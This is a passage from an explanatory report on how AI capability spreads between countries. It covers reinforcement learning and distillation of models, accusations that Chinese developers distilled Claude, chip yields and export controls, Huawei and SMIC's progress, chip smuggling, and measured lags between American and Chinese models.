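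The same study found that larger models levelled off at higher scores, which is less encouraging for a developer with few chips. Its results are also for AIME problems, which are much shorter than the tasks agents now work on. Epoch AI says there is little public data on how RL scales, but judges that RL has probably become substantially more efficient since o1.

On balance, the evidence does not show that followers have slowed down, but it is weaker than the evidence from 2025 because long agentic training came in gradually, without a single release like o1 from which to measure the delay. One sign of difficulty comes from a seller of environments, who told Barber and Denain that trailing companies prefer to buy them for fine-tuning rather than for RL because large-scale RL systems are hard to get working.

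### What distillation passes on

Distillation offers a way around much of this work, because a weaker model (the student) can imitate the answers of a stronger one (the teacher). To distil R1 into Alibaba's Qwen models, DeepSeek reused the 800,000 examples it had made for R1 itself. The scores below, in percent, are for R1, four of the students and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without training in long reasoning:

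| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 671 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
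| GPT-4o | not public | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The smallest student beat GPT-4o at mathematics but did much worse at science and programming. Distillation seems to pass on a way of working through problems more easily than knowledge that a small model has no room to store. The comparison by size is imperfect because the two smallest students started from versions of Qwen already specialised in mathematics.

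For a small model, distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, also worked better than RL. DeepSeek gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model more than 10,000 steps of RL, and it scored 47.0 percent on the AIME, against 72.6 percent for the distilled model of the same size. Distillation can require far less data and compute. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports distilling a 32-billion-parameter model with 920 examples in a few hours, on no more than 16 GPUs. RL alone typically takes more than 10,000 examples, 64 GPUs and 48 hours.

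None of the distilled models in the table matched R1, however, and a model trained only to imitate has no obvious way to overtake its teacher. Epoch AI adds that distilled models may do well on the tests their makers had in mind and worse elsewhere, and it expects followers to need large-scale RL of their own. Distillation can give a late entrant a much better starting model, but it does not give the company's engineers experience of running RL or show them how the teacher's developer chose its tasks.

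### The accusations against Chinese developers

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models in violation of its terms (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). It counted more than 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. According to Anthropic, MiniMax and Moonshot concentrated on coding and the use of software tools. It said DeepSeek asked Claude for reasoning and also used it to grade answers, which would supply the judge RL needs for tasks without a simple right answer. Bloomberg Law reported the accusations the same day in *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026).

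According to Anthropic, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. If that is right, developers can also begin distilling new frontier models soon after they come out. Outsiders cannot easily check the attribution to MiniMax, because Anthropic shared its technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities rather than the public. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since it competes with MiniMax and supports export controls.

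The counts alone do not show how much the three companies gained. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth as many as the examples it used to distil R1, though 920 good examples were enough to teach a model to reason better in mathematics. The evidence of a gain is stronger for MiniMax. Epoch AI estimates that it may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, whereas distilling R1 took around 4 billion. Lambert thinks this much data could meaningfully improve a model.

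Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for export controls on chips. It says people are wrong to treat the fast progress of Chinese companies as proof that the controls have failed, because much of that progress comes from American models and large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips. The point about chips is only partly convincing. A developer needs many chips to train a large student model, but far fewer than it would need to discover the same abilities through RL.

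When Moonshot released K3, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the company of large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). He also alleged that Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models.

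Randy Xia, a member of Moonshot's team, replied in a post quoted in 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. Xia pointed out that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that developing a frontier model in 15 days would be a Guinness world record. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that researchers outside the company also objected that there was no evidence for the claim, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

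Xia's argument works well against the claim that Moonshot built K3 from Fable's answers, because nobody could pretrain a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the size Kimi (2026) gives for K3, in two weeks. It is weaker against the claim that Moonshot used some of those answers near the end of training, since fine-tuning can be quick. The starting date of 1 July is also doubtful, because the US government had ordered Fable 5 shut off in June, which suggests that people were already using it. Moonshot could also have learned from earlier Claude models, as Anthropic had alleged in February.

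There is no good measure of how much of a Chinese model's ability comes from American ones. *America First*, a commentary on the dispute, proposes developing one. Its author believes that K3 borrowed something from American models but does not think this explains all of its abilities, and notes that American companies have adopted techniques from China too. The degree of dependence matters for policy because, if Chinese companies rely heavily on American models, they would slow down whenever the Americans slowed down or restricted access.

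### How high the barrier is

Companies that already train large models have needed months at most to learn reinforcement learning (RL). The algorithm is public, companies sell training environments, and Moonshot has published its sandbox software. Even a new company can learn RL fairly quickly, since DeepSeek, founded in 2023, released R1 within about two years. A country starting in 2026 would have better base models and fuller instructions than DeepSeek had, but it would also have to learn to train agents on much longer tasks.

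The premise that know-how is hard to pass on is therefore weak for RL, at least as RL stood in 2025. It would be stronger if the leaders now had important methods that outsiders could not infer from their models. The leaders have not said whether they do, so this remains possible, but DeepSeek's results on standard agent tests are evidence against it.

Distillation can weaken a follower's own skills. A company that mainly imitates stronger models gets less practice at building environments, catching reward hacking and keeping long runs stable. It may look close to the frontier while it has access to those models, then fall behind quickly if the leaders keep their best ones to themselves. DeepSeek and Moonshot are less exposed to this risk than most because both run RL on a large scale, but a middle power that relied on distillation to save money would be more exposed.

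What remains scarce is compute, because harder tasks need more attempts and larger models gain more from the same recipe.

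## Why chip production is slow to copy

China's best AI models are only months behind the American ones, but Huawei's AI chips are three to four years behind Nvidia's, and Chinese machines for printing advanced chips are even further behind. Slow trials and specialised machines account for much of the difference.

### From design to finished chip

Engineers at a company such as Nvidia or Huawei first describe in code what a chip should do. Specialised software helps them turn this description into a layout of tens of billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. Nvidia sends its layouts to TSMC for manufacturing, while Huawei depends mainly on SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker.

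The fab builds the chips on a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimetres across. For each layer, it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film and uses a lithography machine to project part of the layout onto it. Other machines then etch away the exposed parts, add metal or insulating material, and polish the surface flat. The chips have dozens of layers, so each wafer goes through many hundreds of steps.

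Shorter wavelengths of light can print finer patterns. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres (billionths of a metre), and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5. To produce EUV light, a machine fires lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second, then focuses the light with mirrors that take months to make, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). Only ASML sells EUV machines, for around $250 million each.

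The manufacturer cuts the finished wafer into pieces called dies. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which memory companies make by stacking memory dies. During packaging, machines mount the memory beside the logic dies, which do the computing, on a base with thousands of fine connections. A logic die cannot be much larger than 850 square millimetres, as Epoch AI explains in *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026). Nvidia therefore puts two large dies and eight memory stacks into each Blackwell chip, and a packaging mistake can waste all of them.

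### What yield reveals about know-how

Yield is the share of chips in a production run that work. Suppose making a chip takes 500 steps, and each step has a 99.9 percent chance of not ruining it. The chance that a chip survives every step is 0.999 to the power of 500, or about 61 percent. If engineers raise the success rate of each step to 99.99 percent, about 95 percent of the chips survive. A newcomer whose steps succeed 99 percent of the time would throw away more than 99 of every 100 chips.

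In practice, some steps are riskier than others, and designers can rescue some damaged chips by switching off the faulty parts. Nvidia's main version of the H100, for example, uses 132 of the 144 processor blocks on the die. But the arithmetic shows why two fabs with similar machines can have very different costs.

Large dies make the problem worse, because each one is more likely to contain a defect. If fatal defects fall at random, with an average of D per square millimetre, the yield of a die with area A is

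yield = e^(−D × A)

Epoch AI illustrates this with a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres and an assumed yield of 70 percent. At the same defect density, an 800-square-millimetre AI die would have a yield of 12 percent. Ignoring the wafer's edges, one wafer would produce about 360 working phone chips or 11 working AI dies.

Huawei seems to have moved to smaller dies to raise its yields. Its 2025 AI chip, the Ascend 910C, had two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the 2026 Ascend 950 has two of about 400. At the defect density in Epoch AI's example, this change would raise the share of working dies from about 18 to 35 percent, though each die would also do less computation. SMIC does not publish its yields, so outsiders have to assume a defect density to estimate them.

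Engineers raise yield by tracing defects to particular steps and repeatedly adjusting temperatures, gas flows and timings. Much of the skill is tacit, and the right settings for one step often depend on the others. Feedback is also slow. SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend chip, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC, according to JP Morgan estimates reported by Tom's Hardware. A team that waited for finished chips before each adjustment could complete eight rounds in two years at TSMC's speed but only three at SMIC's. Fabs also inspect wafers during production, so the real disadvantage is smaller.

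### Learning curves

Chipmakers get better with practice. Economists describe this with a learning curve, in which the cost of making one more unit falls by a fixed percentage each time total output doubles. With a learning rate of 20 percent, a chip that costs $100 after the first million units costs $80 after two million, $64 after four million and about $41 after sixteen million.

Irwin and Klenow (1994) measured roughly that rate for DRAM, the standard kind of computer memory, in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*. They used quarterly figures for individual companies, covering seven generations of chips between 1974 and 1992. They also found that a company learned about three times as much from a unit of its own output as from a unit of another company's.

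Even this limited spillover helps a late entrant a lot. Suppose the leader has made 16 million chips and the follower 1 million. If companies learned only from their own output, the follower's costs would be 2.4 times the leader's. If each also learns a third as much from the other's chips as from its own, the follower has the equivalent experience of making 6.3 million chips and the leader 16.3 million, so the follower's costs are only about 1.4 times the leader's.

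Irwin and Klenow found that learning spread as easily between companies in different countries as between companies in the same country. They also found that experience with one generation of chips helped a company little with the next. A latecomer could therefore skip old generations and compete on a new one, where the leaders also had little experience.

Later work suggests that practice matters somewhat less than these figures imply. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, which also uses DRAM data, finds smaller learning effects after accounting for companies making several products at once. The effects are strongest early in a product's life. In the decades these studies cover, companies could buy much the same equipment and hire from one another. Export controls now block some of those channels, so spillovers to Chinese fabs may be weaker than they were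 to Korean ones.

### How South Korea and Taiwan caught up

Samsung entered the DRAM business in 1983. It licensed a chip design from Micron in the United States and production technology from Sharp in Japan, and hired Korean engineers who had worked for American companies. Its first DRAM chip came out about four years after the leaders' versions. By 1988, Samsung had cut the delay to about six months with a later generation, and by 1993 it was the world's largest maker of memory chips.

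Government support and luck both helped Samsung. From 1986, the South Korean government organised joint research by Samsung and two domestic rivals and paid more than half the cost. Samsung lost heavily when memory prices collapsed in the mid-1980s, but its other businesses covered the losses. A 1986 trade agreement then obliged Japanese companies to stop selling chips cheaply in the United States, which raised prices just as Samsung was increasing its output.

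Taiwan took longer. In 1976 a government research institute licensed an already dated process from the American company RCA, which also trained the institute's engineers. The government founded TSMC in 1987 and held nearly half the shares, while the Dutch company Philips bought more than a quarter and supplied technology. Morris Chang, who had spent 25 years at Texas Instruments, led the new company. TSMC started about two generations behind the leaders and overtook Intel in manufacturing around 2018, 42 years after the RCA licence.

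Samsung and TSMC show that late entrants can catch up in chips. But each specialised in one part of the industry and bought its machines from foreign suppliers that wanted the business, so neither had to learn to build lithography machines. China is trying to replace nearly every foreign supplier at once, which neither South Korea nor Taiwan ever did.

### Arizona and Hokkaido

TSMC's fab in Arizona shows how long a new fab takes even for a company that already has the know-how. TSMC announced the project in May 2020 and began volume production in late 2024, using a process that its Taiwanese fabs had introduced about two years earlier. About half of the fab's first 2,200 employees came from Taiwan, and the US government awarded TSMC $6.6 billion in grants. TSMC reports yields that match those in Taiwan. In January 2026 it said a second Arizona fab, for more advanced chips, would start volume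 production in the second half of 2027.

Part of the four and a half years was due to building in the United States. In Kumamoto, Japan, TSMC went from groundbreaking to production in under three years, though that fab makes older chip types. TSMC could send experienced staff to both places and copy settings that already worked, so the projects show that know-how can move quickly between countries when its owner wants it to.

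Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022, is a better test for late entrants. Chipmakers label each new process with a smaller number of nanometres, though the number no longer matches any length on the chip. Japanese companies had stopped at about 40 nanometres in logic chips, and Rapidus wants to go straight to 2. It licensed the process from IBM, sent engineers to learn it in New York State, and bought an EUV machine from ASML. By 2025 the Japanese government had committed about 1.7 trillion yen, more than $11 billion.

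Rapidus started a pilot line in Hokkaido in April 2025, showed working 2-nanometre transistors that July, and plans mass production in 2027. If it succeeds, a newcomer with foreign help will have skipped several generations in about five years. However, working transistors are weak evidence of high yield, and its partner IBM has not mass-produced chips since 2015, so Rapidus has to develop much of its manufacturing skill on its own.

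### SMIC's chips without EUV

ASML has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China. SMIC has only DUV machines, yet it reached what the industry calls 7-nanometre chips in 2022. It uses its latest process, N+3, to make the Kirin 9030 chip in Huawei phones released in late 2025. The research firm SemiAnalysis took one of these chips apart and compared it with a chip made on N6, a process TSMC introduced in 2020.

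*Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) reports that SMIC fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than TSMC's 108 million. SMIC does this through multi-patterning. It prints lines 128 nanometres apart, coats their sides with a thin film, then removes the original lines, leaving two finer lines in place of each. Repeating the procedure leaves four, about 32 nanometres apart.

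Every extra patterning step adds cost and another chance of error. Tom's Hardware explains in its coverage of the Kirin 9030 that the patterns must line up almost perfectly, and that yield can collapse suddenly when errors in the wiring layers exceed a certain limit. STEEL Team and colleagues think SMIC's next process could match the density of TSMC's N5, from 2020, but they expect it to take longer and cost more than the last one. Epoch AI expects SMIC to remain at roughly 5 nanometres until at least the end of the decade.

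High transistor density also doesn't guarantee speed or efficiency. Apple's low-power processor core does 20 percent more integer calculation than Huawei's fastest core while using 1 watt instead of 4.5. Some of that difference is due to Huawei's designs, but much of it comes from the older manufacturing process. In an AI data centre, the same inefficiency raises electricity and cooling costs.

SMIC is also short of capacity. Liang and Li (2026) report in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that fifteen Chinese AI chip designers are competing for its most advanced production lines. More fabs may soon share the work, because the government has directed SMIC to license its N+2 and N+3 processes to its rival Hua Hong. The licence would give Hua Hong a much easier start than SMIC had, and SMIC's engineers could teach it what the documents leave out.

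### Huawei's AI chips and the memory shortage

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will produce 5.9 million. Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic as Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Huawei's output for the year equals about 880,000 H100s in computing power, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. A Hudson Institute publication by David Feith cites a lower estimate, in which Huawei produces 1 to 2 percent as much as the United States.

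Most of the chips depend on foreign memory or on a slower substitute:

| Huawei chip | Estimated units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Lower-bandwidth memory, probably made in China |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

The split is uncertain because Epoch AI inferred it from reported production plans and the memory each chip can use. Chinese companies bought about 13 million foreign HBM stacks in late 2024, before American controls on them took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. After that, chip production depends on how much HBM China can make or smuggle.

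The main Chinese supplier is CXMT, which was founded only in 2016 and which SemiAnalysis describes as the country's leading DRAM maker. CXMT began making HBM in quantity only recently and is about two generations behind the leaders. SemiAnalysis expects it to increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month in 2028.

Even so, Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce only about 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028 if it uses only Chinese HBM. In 2026, Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can give Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much computing out of each gigabyte, for a combined gap of about 200-fold. By 2028 the memory gap should shrink to 11-fold, but Nvidia's newer chips should get 9 times as much computing out of each gigabyte as Huawei's, which leaves a gap of about 100-fold.

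The longer forecast is somewhat better for Huawei. In an optimistic case where China makes HBM on 18 times as many wafers as in 2026, Huawei would produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That would still be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

Huawei may move faster than these forecasts assume. In September 2026 it announced that its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, would be ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*. But an earlier launch doesn't remove the memory shortage.

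Huawei compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's standard system joins 72 chips through its fastest network, and Huawei plans one with 8,192. Connecting so many takes more power and makes the software harder to write. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, so it went back to Nvidia. Huawei's largest known AI data centre, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

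For the years after 2030, Huawei is relying on stacking logic dies vertically, a method it calls LogicFolding. Most of the machines for a two-layer stack fall outside American export controls. Yield is again the difficulty, because both dies have to work. In Epoch AI's example, about half the stacks made from small phone dies would work, but only 1 or 2 percent of those made from 800-square-millimetre dies. Huawei is therefore practising on phone chips first. It plans its first stacked AI chip for 2030. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have one in 2028, made with a much denser process.

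### Building the machines

In early 2025, a secret government project in Shenzhen completed a prototype EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the machine filled almost an entire factory floor and produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. Former ASML engineers, working under false names, built it, and people close to the project said it would have been nearly impossible without them. Other staff salvage parts from old ASML machines. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and put them back together while cameras film their desks, which turns tacit knowledge into a record others can study.

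The Chinese government wants the prototype to make working chips by 2028, though people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. ASML built its first prototype in 2001, and the first commercial chips made with its machines came out in 2019. China has the advantage of knowing that the method works, but it has had trouble matching the mirrors and other optics that the German company Zeiss supplies to ASML.

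In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source that it says is 90 percent Chinese-made. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that it produces 15 watts and is three to five years from mass production. ASML's light sources had roughly that power around 2012 and reached 250 watts, enough for volume production, in 2017. It is therefore possible to develop the light source in five years, but a fab also needs mirrors, stages that move the wafer with extreme precision, and a machine that runs for weeks without failing.

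Jo (2026) reports in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that experts doubt China can build a commercially viable EUV machine within ten years. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 2030 date, since a prototype that makes a few working chips could come years before a machine that a fab can use profitably. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told Jo that China may be publicising its prototypes partly to persuade the United States to lift its restrictions.

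Chinese DUV machines are closer to regular use. *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze* (Sterling, July 2026) reports plans to make five advanced DUV machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML shipped 131 comparable machines in 2025. SMIC is testing another Chinese machine, which Huawei helped bring into its fabs, but *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that this machine uses Zeiss lenses. Zeiss says it sells such lenses only to ASML.

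### Do export controls slow China down or speed it up?

The United States began pressing the Netherlands to block EUV sales to China in 2018. It cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools in 2022, and extended the restrictions to HBM at the end of 2024. Supporters of the controls think they have delayed China by years, while critics think they have pushed China to build an industry it would otherwise have neglected.

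Huawei's phone chips are some of the best evidence of delay. In 2020, Huawei was among the first customers for TSMC's N5 process, alongside Apple. In late 2025, its newest phone chip, made by SMIC, fit about 18 percent fewer transistors into the same area than N5 does. After five years, Huawei was still behind where it had been when the controls took effect. Three people familiar with the EUV project, who had little obvious reason to praise American policy, also told Reuters that the restrictions had slowed China's progress for years and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips.

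The critics' best evidence comes from lithography. Before the controls, Chinese fabs had little reason to choose an unproven domestic machine over a reliable one from ASML, so Chinese toolmakers lacked the customers they needed to gain practice and improve. Sterling quotes Ipek Ozkardeskaya of Swissquote, who calls a Chinese competitor a possible "nightmare scenario" for ASML, and Sanne van der Lugt of the Leiden Asia Centre, who says the controls "successfully created a business case for Chinese lithography". SMIC's customers have also moved towards domestic suppliers. Chinese buyers accounted for 90.8 percent of SMIC's record $3.19 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026 (Ma, 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*).

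But China was already trying to become self-sufficient. It set up a large state investment fund for chips in 2014 and announced its "Made in China 2025" plan the following year. Nobody knows how far these efforts would have gone without the controls. Chinese companies might have put less effort into lithography, but SMIC would almost certainly have bought EUV machines and made better chips sooner.

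Export controls on chipmaking machines and HBM make it harder for Chinese companies to produce AI chips. Blocking finished Nvidia chips reduces the compute available to Chinese AI developers, but it also gives Huawei customers who would probably have preferred Nvidia. The Chinese government seems to value that protected market, since it restricted imports of Nvidia's H20 chip after the United States allowed sales to resume.

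In January 2026 the United States began allowing some sales of the more powerful H200. The Institute for Progress (2026), a Washington think tank, estimated that the rule could permit up to a million chips, with about four times as much computing power as China could manufacture that year. On Epoch AI's higher estimate of Huawei's production, a million H200s would add only slightly more computing power than Huawei makes in 2026. A Council on Foreign Relations report, as described by TrendForce, found that sales of three million would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could make in a year until at least 2028 or 2029.

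The evidence suggests that the export controls have delayed China's production of advanced AI chips, probably by several years, and sped up its work on chipmaking machines. If those machines become good enough to replace ASML's, the controls could eventually help China's chip production more than they have hurt it. That has not happened yet. SMIC's progress has depended heavily on imported DUV machines, and ASML still expects about €9 billion of sales in China in 2026. The US Congress is debating whether to block sales of the advanced DUV machines that ASML can still sell there. A ban would hurt Chinese fabs immediately and give Chinese toolmakers even more customers.

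### Smuggled chips

Smuggling weakens the controls on chips considerably. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI estimated total chip smuggling in two ways. It first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had left legitimate supply chains, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Adjusting for false allegations and undetected cases raised this to about 530,000. It then estimated how many sellers operated in China's grey market and how much each sold, which gave about 700,000. The two results support each other to some extent, but both rely on guesses about how much smuggling stays hidden.

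Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the alleged total. In the first, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company. In the second, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported about 50,000 more Nvidia chips than Nvidia could find in Megaspeed's data centres. Trade records also suggest a large flow. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

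Smuggled Nvidia chips help Chinese AI developers but not Chinese fabs. Smuggled parts are more useful to Huawei, which obtained about $500 million worth of TSMC wafers through another company in 2024. Many of its 2025 chips contained TSMC logic dies and Korean memory, so Huawei's past output is higher than what China could have made alone.

### Years for chips, months for models

The length of China's delay depends on what is being compared:

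| Achievement | Leader | China | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model scores | Anthropic, 2026 | Moonshot, 2026 | About three months |
| AI chip performance | Nvidia | Huawei | Three to four years |
| 7-nanometre-class chips with over 100 million transistors per square millimetre | TSMC N6, 2020 | SMIC N+3, 2025 | About five years |
| First working chips from an EUV machine built at home | ASML's customers, commercial chips in 2019 | Goal of 2028, more likely 2030 | At least nine to eleven years |

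The last comparison understates China's lag, because ASML's date is for commercial chips and China's is for any working chip. The chip rows also understate the difference in quantity, because a Chinese fab that matched an old TSMC process would still have to make chips at a good yield and in far larger numbers.

Chinese AI developers can stay within months of the leaders because they have not had to wait for Chinese chips. They have used imported and smuggled Nvidia chips, Huawei chips with foreign parts, and data centres abroad, which American rules generally allow them to rent. They can also make up for some of the remaining shortage with better methods and distillation, whereas a fab that cannot buy a machine has none of these options.

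The short delay in models therefore depends partly on leaks and exceptions in the chip controls. If Huawei ran out of stockpiled memory and the United States closed the other routes, the long delay in chips would affect Chinese models more. Most middle powers can buy Nvidia chips, so they don't need to copy the supply chain as long as the United States continues to allow the sales.

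## How fast AI capability has spread in practice

Estimates of how far the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones in 2026 range from less than two months to eight months, partly because they define the lag differently.

Researchers usually measure a follower's lag by how long ago the leaders first reached the follower's current score. They can also compare the two scores on a single date, which shows how much better the leader is but not how long the follower will need to catch up. Occasionally somebody tries to reproduce a particular model, and the time until they succeed is the most direct measure of how long copying takes.

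Epoch AI has measured the gap between open-weight and closed models using its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, into one scale. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months and 8 points behind the best closed one.

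These two figures don't match. The highest score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a gap of 8 points should correspond to

8 / 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months.

Most of the mismatch comes from Epoch AI's generous rule for what counts as catching up. Because every score is uncertain, Epoch AI recalculates the scores many times from resampled test results. An open model counts as level with an older closed one if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of these runs. If the rule required the open model to have the higher best estimate, the average lag would be six months. The remaining month of the mismatch may be due to uneven progress, since the leaders' scores jump with each release.

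A model's estimated lag depends heavily on which earlier model it is compared with. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November. K2.6 was therefore eight months behind if measured from GPT-5, the model it had just passed, or five months behind if measured from Gemini 3 Pro, which still scored higher. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which widened K2.6's gap to the leading model from about 6 points to about 8 but changed neither lag in months.

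### Copies of GPT-3

OpenAI published GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in May 2020. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, published by Rethink Priorities, traces how other developers came to have similar models. Google's sister company DeepMind produced a better model, Gopher, within seven months. Meta's OPT-175B, the first successful attempt to replicate GPT-3 itself, appeared after 23 months.

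The seven-month figure, which counts from GPT-3's publication, slightly understates how long DeepMind took to catch up. Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published GPT-3 four months earlier, and counting from then, DeepMind took about 11 months. DeepMind also delayed its paper on Gopher, the model that caught up, by about nine months, so for months outsiders could not have known that anyone had matched GPT-3.

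Meta's copy was much cheaper than the original, by Cottier's estimates:

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Published | May 2020 | May 2022 |
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All compute, including experiments and failed runs | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Length of project | 92 days | 78 days |

The estimates are rough, and the total for GPT-3 could be between $15 million and $130 million. Meta's project took about 78 days, so most of the 23 months passed before it began. Meta benefited from the wait because newer Nvidia chips could be up to six times as efficient and other developers had released software for training very large models.

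Cottier argues that DeepMind and Google could have started on a model like GPT-3 sooner, because they already had the chips, data and engineers, but they were not convinced that such models would be useful or that bigger ones would be predictably better. Google took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3. This source of delay has largely gone, since no serious AI developer in 2026 doubts that large language models are worth building.

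For everyone else, the main obstacle was the cost of compute, followed by the need for engineering skill. The average project spent about 16 times as much on compute as on salaries. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, tried to replicate GPT-3 but had not succeeded when Cottier wrote. He was 85 percent confident that every model of this kind built in the first two years involved a company that worked on machine learning and had more than $10 million.

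Cottier also estimated how far money could replace skill. With a compute budget of about $2 million, only the top three to seven AI laboratories had the talent and hardware to replicate GPT-3, because the budget left almost no room for mistakes. With about $10 million, four people with two years of relevant experience between them would have been enough, since they could afford inefficient training and failed runs. Know-how was therefore a barrier, but a developer could overcome it by spending five times as much on compute. These sums are tiny by 2026 standards, and nobody has made a similar estimate for a current frontier model.

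Secrecy would probably not have protected OpenAI for long. Cottier estimates that if OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor the scaling research behind it, another developer would have made one of the two discoveries about six months later, with a range of one to 18 months.

### From GPT-4 to 2026

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no Chinese model surpassed its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index until May 2024, 14 months later. This is the longest gap Epoch AI found in its comparison of American and Chinese models since 2023. The average gap was seven months and the shortest was four.

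The 14-month lag may reflect slow American progress at the time rather than unusually weak Chinese models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month after the first Chinese model passed GPT-4, scored only about 4 points more than GPT-4 had. Among models without training in long reasoning, the best scores rose by about 6 points a year. A 7-point gap equals a 14-month lag at that pace, but only a six-month lag at the later pace of 14 points a year. A lag measured in months can therefore shrink just because the leaders have sped up, as the lag formula also predicts.

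Chinese developers took somewhat less time to surpass o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. No Chinese model had done so when Epoch AI made the comparison, though DeepSeek's R1 had followed o1 within months. Kimi K2.5 narrowly surpassed o3 in late January 2026, about nine months after o3's release.

Open-weight models seem to have stayed closer to the frontier than Chinese models have. Between January 2023 and October 2025 they were three months behind on average, compared with four in 2026. Some of the difference between these figures and China's seven months comes from how Epoch AI decided that a model had caught up. For China, it required a score within one point of the older model's, which is usually stricter than the 5 percent rule it used for open-weight models. Most leading Chinese models are also open-weight, so in recent years the two comparisons have covered many of the same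 models.

An increase from three months to four is too small to establish that open models are falling further behind, especially since the second period was only five months long. SemiAnalysis found the opposite trend. It divided recent history into eras and measured how long open models took to match the first closed model of each era, and that time halved with each new era. But the result depends on how it chose the eras, models and benchmarks, and the first model of an era is easier to match than the best model on a given day.

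### DeepSeek V4 and the choice of tests

In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It concluded that the model was about as capable as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

CAISI treated the models like students taking the same exam. If a model has capability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of solving the task is

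p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

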